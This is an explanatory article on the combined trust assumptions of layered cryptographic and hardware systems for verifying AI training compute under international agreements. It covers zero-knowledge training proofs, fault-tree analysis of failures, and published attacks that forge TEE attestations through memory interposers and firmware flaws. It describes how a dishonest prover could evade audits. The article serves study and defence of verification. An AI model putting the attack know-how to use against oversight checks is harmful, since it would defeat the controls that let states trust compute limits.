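# The combined trust assumptions of layered AI verification systems

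## What is a layered AI verification stack?

A layered AI verification stack is a set of technical tools used together to support one claim about AI work, such as how much computation went into training a model. The prover, usually a state answering for the companies on its territory, makes the claim, and the verifier decides whether to accept it.

Researchers use the word "layer" in more than one way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers, ranging from security features inside AI chips to whistleblower programmes, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. In the kind of stack described here, no single tool could verify the claim alone. A network card records traffic, a log preserves the record, and a proof checks arithmetic.

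### The problem

Suppose two rival states agree that no training run may use more than a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a strict limit of 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring from 10^22. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, took about 38 times that limit. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in the published version of the proposal, concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Governments have taken smaller steps. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A compute limit would require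 far more, because each side would need a way to check the other.

No state is likely to allow the most obvious check, in which inspectors read the code and data, copy the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and repeat the run. The repeat would cost as much as the original, and the inspectors would leave with everything worth stealing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the general difficulty the transparency-security tradeoff. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort.

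In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya makes worst-case assumptions about both sides. The prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules covertly, and the verifier is a similar alliance that wants to use the inspection to steal weights, code and data.

The stack checks only a run that the prover has declared. Finding a hidden data centre is a separate task, because checking the declared run will not reveal one.

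### The tools

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A commitment uses a hash to lock in the contents of a file without revealing them. The prover publishes the file's hash today, and when it hands over the file later, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. If an outsider could plausibly guess the contents and check each guess against the hash, the prover mixes in a secret random value before hashing.

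A Merkle tree extends this to large collections. It hashes every item, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. To show that one item belongs to a collection of a billion, the prover reveals that item and about thirty neighbouring hashes, and keeps everything else private. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking AI training, hashes each item together with its position number, so the root also fixes the order of the items.

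A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a particular secret key. The holder signs with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and detect any later change to the message.

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which code it is running. The signing key is normally built into the chip during manufacture. A remote verifier can therefore tell the expected program from an altered one, as long as the chip and its maker are trustworthy.

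A succinct proof is a short cryptographic proof that a long computation followed its program. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that software first rewrites the computation as a large set of equations. The proof then convinces the verifier that the prover has values that satisfy all of them. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing else about those values. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, is an environment that runs an ordinary program and produces such a proof of the run, so engineers don't have to design new equations for each program.

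An append-only log is a public record in which each new entry includes a hash of what came before. Anyone who kept an earlier copy can detect a change to an old entry, because every later hash would change too.

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes random values at set times. Nobody should be able to predict or choose a value beforehand, and anyone can check it afterwards. A beacon is useful for selecting what to audit when neither side wants the other to choose.

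### Assumptions, soundness and confidentiality

All of these tools depend on trust assumptions, which are conditions that must be true for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee itself does not establish. For example, a valid signature shows that somebody used a particular key, but it cannot show whether a thief has copied the key.

The stack provides two main kinds of guarantee. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with very small probability. Confidentiality means that checking a claim reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed to disclose. Soundness protects the verifier and confidentiality protects the prover, and an assumption may matter for only one of them. For example, if the prover learns early what will be audited, it can cheat everywhere else, but its secrets remain safe. If the verifier learns the random value inside a commitment, it may be able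 to guess the contents, but the prover can't pass a false claim any more easily.

### A design for verifying a training run

In June 2026 three researchers in Paris combined most of these tools in one design. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, start with a training specification, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It covers the model's layers, the numerical precision, the order in which machines add up their results and the rule for drawing batches from the dataset. The specification stays private. Before training, the prover publishes one hash that binds it to everything else:

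h = H( H(specification) ‖ R(initial weights) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ H(claims) )

Here H is a hash function, R is a Merkle root, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The claims include a public upper limit on total FLOP.

At this point the prover has only made a declaration. To tie it to physical work, the verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The prover then runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. Because the verifier picks the items after publication, the prover cannot prepare the step in advance.

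At every training step, software on the chips computes Merkle roots for six blocks of numbers in each layer and links the roots into a chain of hashes. The prover supplies all of these roots and could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. The design therefore adds an independent observer that hashes the traffic between machines. The observer can be a tap that the verifier owns or a network card that attests to its own code.

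The compute limit is then enforced by counting operations. The design covers dense models, which use every weight to process every piece of text, so the specification determines f, the number of operations in a step. Each step proof carries a running total, F(t) = F(t−1) + f, and the prover cannot produce a valid proof if F(t) exceeds the limit. To cheat, a prover would have to train a larger model than it declared, or use more data or more steps. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, each of these is detectable. A wider model produces a Merkle tree of the wrong shape, undeclared data are not included under the dataset's root, and extra steps cause extra rounds of traffic between machines.

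The audit begins once the record can no longer change. The verifier signs the last link of the chain, and only then reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed selects the steps, layers and individual numbers that the prover must account for. The prover reloads the weights it stored for a chosen step, repeats the computation on its own chips and passes the results to a zkVM. The zkVM runs a small public program that checks the selected numbers without repeating the training step.

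The authors work through a toy case, a two-layer network split across two machines. For one audited number on the first machine, the program:

1. checks that the row of inputs belongs under its published root;
2. checks that the column of weights belongs under the root of the weights;
3. multiplies and adds the two, rounding exactly as the chip does, and compares the result with the committed output;
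4. applies the network's activation function, which here replaces negative numbers with zero, and checks the answer against its own root;
5. finds that same answer at the expected place in the message that the network observer hashed.

The last check connects the prover's own records to something the prover did not write. At full scale, the verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the weights, data or specification. It can still infer the number of layers and the model's rough size from public information.

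Proving only a sample of the multiplications makes the proofs affordable, but a deviation may go undetected, with a probability that depends on the sample size. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, proving every multiplication in a single step would take an estimated hundred thousand times as much work as proving a sample. Even the sampled proof of one full step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours and cost around $14,000, so most audits would cover much smaller pieces.

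The authors separately estimate that the checks add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training itself, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. The checks need identical bits, but computer arithmetic rounds after every operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The authors measured this slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2 percent on a model with 7 billion weights and eight chips, then applied the figure to a model almost sixty times larger. The hashing share, 0.5 to 1.5 percent, assumes software that they have yet to optimise. The total also leaves out a further slowdown when a run splits single layers across several chips, as large runs commonly do. The estimate is still far below the one for earlier proof methods, which Baker and colleagues put at about 500,000 times the cost of training.

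This is a proposal, and nobody has deployed it. Its authors think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest problem concerns backpropagation, the half of a training step that works out how to adjust the weights. As of June 2026, nobody had proved it in zero knowledge for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use, and a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. The training system that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists as representative in November 2026 handles only light fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion weights, and proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training run and models that activate only some of their weights at a time, both of which have become important for frontier AI.

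### The running example

The running example is an invented composite based on this design. In it, the prover is a state that has declared a training run and promised to stay under an agreed FLOP ceiling, and the verifier is a rival state.

1. The prover publishes its commitment to the specification, the initial weights, the dataset and the ceiling.
2. During the run, an attested network card in each server hashes the traffic between machines and signs the resulting roots. The attestation tells the verifier which code the card is running.
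3. The card's roots and the prover's own roots go into an append-only log, which freezes when the run ends.
4. After the freeze, a public randomness beacon publishes a value. A rule that both states accepted beforehand turns this value into a list of steps, layers and numbers to audit.
5. The prover repeats the selected pieces and produces a succinct proof. It then wraps this in a second, much smaller proof, which shows that the first one is valid.
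6. The verifier's software checks the wrapped proof against the log, the card's signatures and the beacon value, and accepts or rejects the claim.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat the beacon and the outer wrapper as optional additions to the base design, which relies on the verifier's committed seed. They mention a public beacon only for some variants. A beacon spares the verifier from guarding a secret seed for months. For the wrapper, they name Groth16, which gives very small proofs that are quick to check. But Groth16 needs a trusted setup, in which the people running it generate public parameters once from secret inputs and must then destroy those inputs. Anyone who kept the inputs could forge proofs.

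Each step in the example takes the output of earlier steps as given. The proof shows that the audited numbers match the roots in the log, but whether those roots describe real traffic depends on the card. Whether the prover could have prepared for the audit depends on the beacon and on when the freeze happens. If the prover gets the card to sign hashes of invented traffic, every later step can work as designed and the verifier will still accept a false claim.

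## How do the assumptions of the layers add up?

The failure of any layer, not just the network card, can defeat the whole stack, because no other layer does the same job. Each layer works only if its own assumptions are true, so the verifier depends on every assumption of every layer.

### Writing the failure as a formula

Fault tree analysis is a standard method in safety engineering for this kind of problem. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how an analyst starts from the event to be avoided and works backwards to the basic failures that could cause it. Here, that event is the verifier accepting a false claim.

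Take three layers: the network card, the log and the proof. To keep the example small, suppose that only five things can go wrong:

- K: someone extracts the card's signing key.
- H: someone breaks the hash function, which the log and the proof both use.
- O: the log's operator rewrites old entries.
- M: nobody has kept an earlier copy of the log to compare.
- V: the verifier's software has a bug that makes it accept bad proofs.

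If "+" means "or" and "·" means "and", the three layers fail as follows:

card = K
log = H + O·M
proof = H + V

A false claim can get through if any layer fails, so the formula for the stack joins all three with "or":

F = K + (H + O·M) + (H + V) = K + H + V + O·M

The second H drops out because "H or H" is the same as H. The result shows all four cut sets, {K}, {H}, {V} and {O, M}. Each is a smallest group of failures that together let a false claim through. A stolen key, a broken hash function or a software bug is enough by itself, so each is a single point of failure. A dishonest log operator is not enough, because anyone with an old copy of the log could expose the change. NASA describes single failures as often the weak links of a system, and engineers usually work on them first.

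Negating the formula shows that the verifier is safe if and only if the key, the hash function and the software are all sound, and either the operator is honest or somebody has kept a copy.

Real designs have longer formulas. For example, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use two hash functions. The network observer uses SHA-256, which hardware computes quickly, and the prover's own records use Poseidon, which takes little computation to check inside a proof. Some audited numbers are hashed with both, so the single H above would become two assumptions.

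The formula shows how a false claim could get through, but a prover would still have to discover the weakness and use it. Under Cankaya's worst-case assumptions about the prover, the verifier should expect the prover to do both. The formula covers only the failures that the analyst thought of.

### Residual error and false assumptions

Cryptographers usually attach a very small number to each tool. Suppose that an audit misses a deviation with probability 10^-20, that a succinct proof lets a false statement through with probability 2^-100, and that a forger defeats a commitment with probability 2^-128. A verifier who needs all three adds the errors:

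10^-20 + 2^-100 + 2^-128 ≈ 10^-20

The layers' errors add up to the residual error, which is the chance of accepting a false claim when all the assumptions are true. This total is almost exactly equal to the sampling error, because the proof's error is less than a ten-billionth of the sampling error and the commitment's error is smaller still.

Even the residual error can be much larger than the figure a designer quotes for one layer. The 10^-20 comes from the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, in which the verifier checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from the output of one operation. If 1 percent of the numbers are wrong, each check has a 99 percent chance of missing them, so the chance that every check misses them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. But this calculation applies only if the audit has already selected a step, layer and operation where the prover cheated.

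For the whole run, the authors add up five main sources of error:

1. The prover might open a commitment to two different values.
2. The audit might pick a bad step but miss the bad numbers inside it.
3. The audit might miss all the bad steps.
4. The proof system might accept a false statement.
5. The prover might predict the verifier's secret seed, or the verifier might change it.

They also add small terms for forged signatures and for the method that turns the seed into a random selection. In their main example, the verifier audits 1,000 steps and the prover has cheated in 1 percent of all steps. The chance of missing every bad step is then 0.99^1000, or about 4.3 × 10^-5 (roughly 1 in 23,000), which is far larger than the 10^-20.

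The figure also depends on how much the prover cheats. If it cheats in only 0.1 percent of steps, the same audit misses all of them about 37 percent of the time. If it cheats in one step out of a million, the audit almost always misses it. The paper therefore calls its scheme "detection-grade". Such misses matter less when the goal is to limit computation, because a prover can't hide a much larger training run inside one step.

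None of these calculations covers the chance that an assumption is false. Anyone can work out from a key's length how many guesses an attacker would need to find it, but not whether an employee copied the key or a mathematician has found a shortcut that makes guessing unnecessary. The verifier has to judge those risks from experience, tests and the incentives of the people involved, and will probably estimate them in percentages rather than powers of two.

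The two quantities fit together in one inequality:

P(accepting a false claim) ≤ P(at least one assumption is false) + residual error

The inequality pessimistically counts every false assumption as a successful attack. If there is a 1 percent chance that at least one assumption is false, reducing the residual error from 10^-20 to 10^-40 makes no practical difference.

NASA's handbook for fault tree analysts gives similar advice. It calls a calculated probability of 10^-9 or lower for the event to be avoided "fictitious", because such a result generally means that the analyst has missed a more likely cause. It also tells analysts to expect relatively high contributions from human error and from single causes that disable several parts at once.

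### Bounds on the chance of failure

Suppose the verifier estimates the chance of false assumptions at 10 percent for the card, 2 percent for the log and 5 percent for the proof. What is the chance that at least one layer fails?

It must be at least 10 percent, since a failure of the card alone is enough. It can't be more than 10 + 2 + 5 = 17 percent, because adding the three counts every possible failure at least once. In general:

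largest single chance ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ sum of all the chances

If the sum is more than 100 percent, the upper bound is 100 percent. These bounds hold however the failures are related. The chance that at least one layer fails is 10 percent if the log and the proof fail only when the card fails too, and 17 percent if no two layers can fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95), or 16.2 percent.

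Independence is a strong claim, even for the purely mathematical parts. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observes that a party that breaks one cryptographic assumption can reduce the trust in any other. The verifier doesn't need to settle whether the layers are independent, because the sum is a safe estimate either way. Failures that tend to happen together lower the total risk when every layer is necessary, but raise it when checks are duplicated, since one event can defeat both.

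A verifier doesn't know which of its assumptions are false, so each additional assumption it needs can add risk, even if that assumption is no weaker than the others. If 20 necessary assumptions are independent and each has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 18 percent. This differs from a chain whose links have known strengths. Every link in the chain carries the same load, so the weakest one breaks first, and adding stronger links makes no difference.

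The saying therefore gives only the lower bound. It is more useful as a guide to what to repair. In the three-layer example with independent failures, removing all doubt about the card would cut the total from 16.2 to 6.9 percent, while doing the same for the log would cut it only to 14.5 percent.

### What composition theorems contribute

A stack can fail even when every layer's assumptions are true, and the formula so far leaves out this possibility. Two protocols can each be secure alone but become insecure when an attacker uses messages from one against the other. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, notes that some natural protocols meet an earlier definition of security but fail when just two copies run at the same time.

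A composition theorem gives conditions under which a designer can safely join separately proven parts. In Canetti's framework, the argument for a log would go roughly like this:

1. The designer describes an ideal log, an imaginary trusted party that records entries and never changes them.
2. The designer proves that the real log is as good as the ideal one. For every attack on the real log, there must be an attack on the ideal log with the same effect. An outside observer who interacts with the attacker throughout must be unable to tell the two situations apart, except with negligible probability.
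3. The designer proves that the rest of the stack is secure when it uses the ideal log.
4. The theorem then allows the designer to replace the ideal log with the real one.

The observer in step 2 represents everything else that might be happening at the time, including other protocols and other attackers. This makes the test much harder to pass than a test of the log alone, and it is why the result still holds in a larger system.

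The theorem does not remove any of the assumptions behind the parts. If the proof about the log depends on a secure hash function and an honest operator, so does the proof about the complete stack. The theorem also covers only parts that pass the strict test and run separately from one another. Parts that share something, such as one randomly chosen hash function, need extended theorems, which Canetti leaves to other papers. A designer can represent a physical device, such as the network card, as an ideal box in the mathematics, but only physical evidence can show whether the real device behaves like the box.

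Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not claim this kind of security for their design. Their confidentiality analysis covers sequential proofs within one audit session, but not audits that run at the same time or share public parameters. A state with three training runs under audit at the same time would therefore also have to assume that the audits don't interfere with each other.

### A separate tally for each party

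The formula above describes only soundness, which is the verifier's concern. The prover needs a different formula for the event that its secrets leak. Both sides need a third for the event that the system stops working or rejects an honest claim. Rejecting an honest claim could do serious harm, because the other state may treat the rejection as evidence of cheating.

A single list of trust assumptions isn't enough, because the prover and the verifier depend on different properties of the same commitment. A commitment has to be binding, so that whoever made it can't change the contents later, and hiding, so that nobody else can read the contents early. When the prover commits to its data, binding protects the verifier and hiding protects the prover. When the verifier commits to its audit seed, binding protects the prover by stopping the verifier from switching to a more convenient seed after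 seeing the record, and hiding protects the verifier by stopping the prover from learning what will be audited.

The network tap is a harder case. In the design where the verifier owns the tap, the device mixes a secret key into its hashes so that the verifier can't test guesses about the traffic. The prover must therefore trust the verifier's own device to keep the key from the verifier. The verifier must trust that the prover has not tampered with the tap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume the key stays secret and leave both tampering and collusion unsolved.

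If other assumptions fail, only honest claims are affected. The design needs software that converts the prover's training code into the formal specification. A bug in this converter would make an honest prover's proofs fail but would not make a dishonest prover's proofs pass. Similarly, if the prover has lost the data for an audited step, the verifier rejects the claim instead of picking another step. This rule prevents a prover from avoiding an audit by losing the evidence, but it also means an honest prover's claim is rejected if its storage fails.

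Chips occasionally corrupt a number without reporting an error, an estimated 100 to 1,000 times or so in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. A single fault looks the same as a deliberate change, so an honest prover might fail an audit and a dishonest one might blame its hardware.

| Assumption | If false, could a false claim pass? | Could secrets leak? | Could an honest claim fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
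| Nobody can find two files with the same hash | Yes | No | No |
| The random values in the prover's commitments stay secret | No | Yes | No |
| The tap hashes only real traffic | Yes | No | No |
| The tap's key stays hidden from the verifier | No | Yes | No |
| The converter describes the training code correctly | No | No | Yes |
| The prover's stored data survive until the audit | No | No | Yes |
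| Chips make no unreported errors | Possibly | No | Yes |

It also matters who can make an assumption true. The prover can buy more disks to protect its stored data, but it can do much less about the key inside the verifier's tap.

### Kinds of assumption

Assumptions also differ in how they can fail. A mathematical assumption is that some problem is too hard for anyone to solve, such as finding two files with the same hash. If it fails, it fails at once for every device that relies on it. A physical assumption is about objects, for example that nobody can extract a key from a chip. It can fail for one chip and hold for another, and it depends heavily on how much time and money the attacker has. An institutional assumption is that an organisation follows its rules. A change of government or management can make it false years after both sides accepted it.

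Institutional assumptions also vary in how many people must be honest. Suppose that five organisations share a task, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of being dishonest. The result depends greatly on the rule that the system uses:

| What the system needs | Cut sets | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | Five, with one member each | 41% |
| A majority is honest | Ten, with three members each | 0.9% |
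| At least one is honest | One, with five members | 0.001% |

The last rule, often called an honest-minority assumption, looks far safer than the others, but its small chance of failure depends on the five organisations being independent. If one government can give orders to all five, the chance of failure is at least the chance that it gives the order.

The assumptions also differ in whether anyone would notice if they failed. If a randomness beacon stops publishing, both sides know immediately. If an operator rewrites a log, anyone with an earlier copy can prove the change. But a thief who copies a signing key leaves the original in place, and the forged signatures look the same as real ones, so the verifier could accept false claims for years.

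In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Naor proposed a way to make this difference precise for mathematical assumptions. A security proof normally shows that either a system is secure or some assumption is false. This helps only if people can find out that the assumption is false. Naor therefore asked whether a designer could publish a challenge that someone could solve if the assumption were false, and how hard it would be to check the answer.

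Naor calls the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard "efficiently falsifiable", because the designer can publish a challenge whose solution is a pair of large prime numbers, and anyone can check the pair quickly. For other assumptions, the challenge may have to be much larger and checking may take much longer, especially if the attack rarely succeeds. The general claim that a signature scheme is secure is harder still to falsify, and is only "somewhat falsifiable". An attacker may ask for signatures on messages of its choice before attempting a forgery, so no fixed puzzle captures the attack, and the checker has to run the attacker's program to see whether it works.

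Some assumptions fall outside all these classes. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption, for example, holds that anyone who can produce a pair g^z and h^z from two public numbers, g and h, must know the exponent z. To refute it, a critic would need to find a program that produces such pairs and show that no other program could recover the exponent. The claim that a proof system is zero-knowledge, which the prover relies on for confidentiality, is hard to refute for a similar reason. Naor does not conclude that such systems are unsafe. A designer can often derive the zero-knowledge claim from an assumption that is easier to test.

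Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyze the security of their design by treating a hash function as though its outputs were completely random. This is a common shortcut, but no real function behaves this way. Naor points out that when designers replace the imaginary function with a real one, they often need an assumption no simpler than "this system is secure".

Even an efficiently falsifiable assumption can fail in secret, because a public challenge works only if whoever can solve it publishes the answer. A state that could forge the card's signatures would have good reason to keep quiet. Naor's classes also don't reflect how long experts have tried and failed to break an assumption, which Naor acknowledges is a major reason for trusting one. Naor hoped that designers would eventually find similarly testable assumptions about physical attacks and human users. In a verification stack, a verifier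 has the least basis for calculations about those assumptions.

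## What must be true for secure hardware to be believed?

In the running example, the network card depends most heavily on physical assumptions. The verifier can't watch the card operate, so it relies on the card's attestation. To believe the attestation, it has to trust a chain of keys that starts with the chip's maker.

### From the maker's key to the verifier's decision

Researchers have studied this kind of chain most closely in server processors. Many of these offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area (often called an enclave) that even the server's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one.

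AMD's chain, which Shen and Qin describe in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), shows what a verifier has to assume at each step:

1. AMD uses a root key to certify the keys of genuine chips. The verifier assumes honest manufacture, meaning that AMD has built no backdoor into the chip, guards the root key and never certifies a fake.
2. Each chip derives its own signing key from a secret seed stored in its hardware. The verifier assumes that nobody has misused or stolen the seed or the key.
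3. The signing key also depends on the version of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and manages its security. The verifier assumes that the versions it accepts are current and have no serious flaw.
4. When a protected virtual machine starts, the chip hashes the initial contents of its memory. This hash is called the measurement, and the chip signs a report that contains it. The verifier assumes that the chip measures what it really runs.
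5. The verifier checks that nobody has revoked the chip's certificate. It assumes that someone noticed any theft of the key and that the revocation list is up to date.
6. The verifier compares the report with its acceptance policy, such as a list of approved measurements and a minimum firmware version. It assumes that the policy is complete, so that nothing harmful can satisfy it.

AMD protects the third step with repeated hashing. Firmware versions have numbers from 0 to 255, and in simplified form the seed for version v is:

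seed(v) = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

An attacker who breaks version 10 can compute the seed for version 9 by hashing once more, but can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 11. The attacker therefore can't pass off an old version as a new one, so a verifier can refuse old versions. This works only while the root seed stays secret.

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. A flaw in code permanently built into the chip let them run their own firmware, but only under the lowest version number, so the hashing was still working as AMD intended. However, the chip blocked firmware only from reading the fuses that store the seed, not from writing to them, and write access was enough to recover the seed. With it, an attacker could forge reports for any firmware version, including unreleased ones.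 A policy that required the latest firmware would accept these forgeries.

Honest manufacture is a much stronger assumption between rival states than in ordinary business. Chip makers know their chips' signing keys, or the secrets that produce them, as Sakurai notes in *TEE Anchor* (2026). If a company colluding with the prover made the network card, as Cankaya's worst case allows, the prover could forge an attestation without attacking the card. If the card came from the verifier's country, the verifier would have less reason to doubt its attestations, but the prover would have to worry that the card could secretly leak the prover's data.

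A policy can also have gaps that are easy to miss. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on encrypted connections to attested servers. An attacker could silently divert a connection from the genuine server to a compromised one, because the protocol checked the software but not the server's location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. In the running example, a policy that accepts any genuine card with the right code would accept a card that sits on a laboratory bench and hashes invented traffic. The verifier needs a list of individual cards and a way to know which server each one is in.

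Reports also go out of date. In a small test on an emulated security chip, Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, replayed an old report, and the checking software rejected it because it lacked the verifier's new random number. Even a fresh report covers only what the chip measured, usually the program as first loaded, so an attacker can later exploit a bug in approved code without changing the measurement. Sokolov concludes that attestation moves trust without removing the need for it, since someone must still trust the hardware maker and the party that checks the report.

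### The physical attacks of 2025

Most of an enclave's data sit in memory modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts whatever it sends there. Intel's early version of SGX for personal computers used encryption that varied with every write. Intel switched to a deterministic method on servers to protect up to 1 terabyte instead of 512 megabytes. With this method, the same data at the same address always give the same encrypted result until the key changes. AMD's method is also deterministic. Someone watching the memory can't decrypt it directly but can see when a value repeats, and repeated values can reveal secrets, including signing keys.

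In the autumn of 2025, academic teams published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the computer. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reported WireTap in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues presented the third attack in *TEE.fail*.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
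| Researchers | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Limited access to the motherboard | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Memory type | DDR4 (older) | DDR4 (older) | DDR5 (newer) |
| Products affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA Confidential Computing |
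| Main result | Read protected memory | Extracted an Intel attestation key | Extracted an Intel attestation key, and software keys on AMD |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which made the threat seem unlikely. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. They extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated fully up to date, so the machine would have passed an ordinary check of firmware and revocation. The key let them sign reports for programs that ran without any protection.

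An interposer can reach Intel's attestation keys because they pass through main memory. AMD uses a separate security processor to sign reports. On AMD machines, the team instead extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a protected virtual machine.

NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, produce their own attestations, but these don't establish which computer a GPU is attached to. Software protected by the main processor (CPU) has to establish that, and the verifier trusts this software only because of the CPU's attestation. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's attestation, they didn't need to break a GPU's key. They presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and ran the workload unprotected. The GPU's attestation therefore didn't protect against a stolen CPU key. In the notation of the fault formula,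 the GPU layer fails if "GPU key + CPU key" is true, meaning that either key has been stolen.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of their products' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. When the researchers disclosed the attack, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it in the wild.

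### Attacks and fixes in 2026

Newer attacks work without stealing a key. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, an attack that uses $159 worth of parts. Their interposer works at the memory's full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and needs physical access only once, because the rest of the attack happens in software.

*DDRop* exploits a different weakness in the same memory protection. The encryption keeps data secret but does not let the processor check whether the data are current. The interposer discards selected writes, so the processor keeps using old contents that the attacker has prepared. On Intel TDX, the researchers replaced the measurement of a rogue virtual machine with that of an approved one. The processor then signed the false report with its genuine key. Intel's stronger memory integrity setting does not prevent this forgery.

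Another attack from the same month needs no equipment. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how software that manages virtual machines on an AMD server can misdirect the security processor's reads and writes while the server starts up. This keeps important memory protections from taking effect, so the attacker can read and change protected memory or forge valid reports.

Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix for deterministic encryption. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its next server processors and focus on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. But TEE.fail and *DDRop* both defeated TDX, so the change alone is not a remedy.

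The available fixes try to show who controls a machine. In Intel's scheme, the owner signs a certificate that contains the processor's unique number. AMD can give a cloud provider's machines a signing key that identifies the provider. Sakurai's design works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about 5 milliseconds to each check. A customer can then confirm that a processor belongs to, say, a large cloud company with guarded buildings, and isn't on an attacker's desk. All these schemes assume that the owner is trustworthy. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the owner's machines.

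### When the prover owns the data centre

In a verification agreement, the prover would sign the ownership certificate. Even if the certificate correctly identifies the building, the attack could take place there.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its servers. Even there, Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to protect against. Between rival states, a verifier can't assume that physical attacks won't happen, because the prover employs the technicians and controls the operating system. The prover can also practise in secret on a replica, as Cankaya points out, and use only the attacks that work reliably. *Battering RAM* reports that its attack leaves no trace. Attack equipment costing $1,000 would add only 0.001% to the cost of a $100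 million training run.

The unique numbers are still useful if the verifier records them itself when the cards are installed. A forged report must then appear to come from a listed card, so a key stolen from any other card would not work. But the prover holds every listed card and could try to extract a key from one of them.

The three-layer formula gave the card only one way to fail, a stolen key. A fuller version is:

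card = M + P + (K + X)·R

- M: the maker builds in a backdoor or certifies a fake card.
- P: the policy accepts a card or program that it should reject.
- K: someone extracts the card's signing key.
- X: someone makes a genuine card sign a false measurement.
- R: the verifier doesn't find out in time to revoke the card.

If the verifier always learned of an attack promptly, K and X would do little harm. But after an attack that leaves no trace, R is almost certain to be true, and either K or X is then enough to defeat the card. Outdated firmware doesn't need its own letter, because its danger is that it makes K or X easier.

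These researchers attacked server processors, not network cards. A memory interposer would have nothing to intercept on a card that kept its keys and working data inside a single chip. The verifier would still have to consider other ways of opening or manipulating the chip, and M and P would be unaffected.

### What survives when an enclave leaks

An enclave is supposed to run the program as written (integrity) and prevent the host from seeing inside (secrecy). Attackers can break secrecy without breaking integrity. For example, *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can read data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors. Whether this matters to a verifier depends on whose secrets the enclave holds.

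Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, represent a secure processor as an ideal box of the kind used in Canetti's framework. The host installs a program in the box and gives it an input. The box runs the program, keeps its memory private, and returns the output with a signature:

signature = Sign(maker's key; session, enclave number, program, output)

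The signature shows that this program produced this output. In the model, every processor signs with a single key belonging to the manufacturer. This is a simplification, since real machines use a long chain of certificates.

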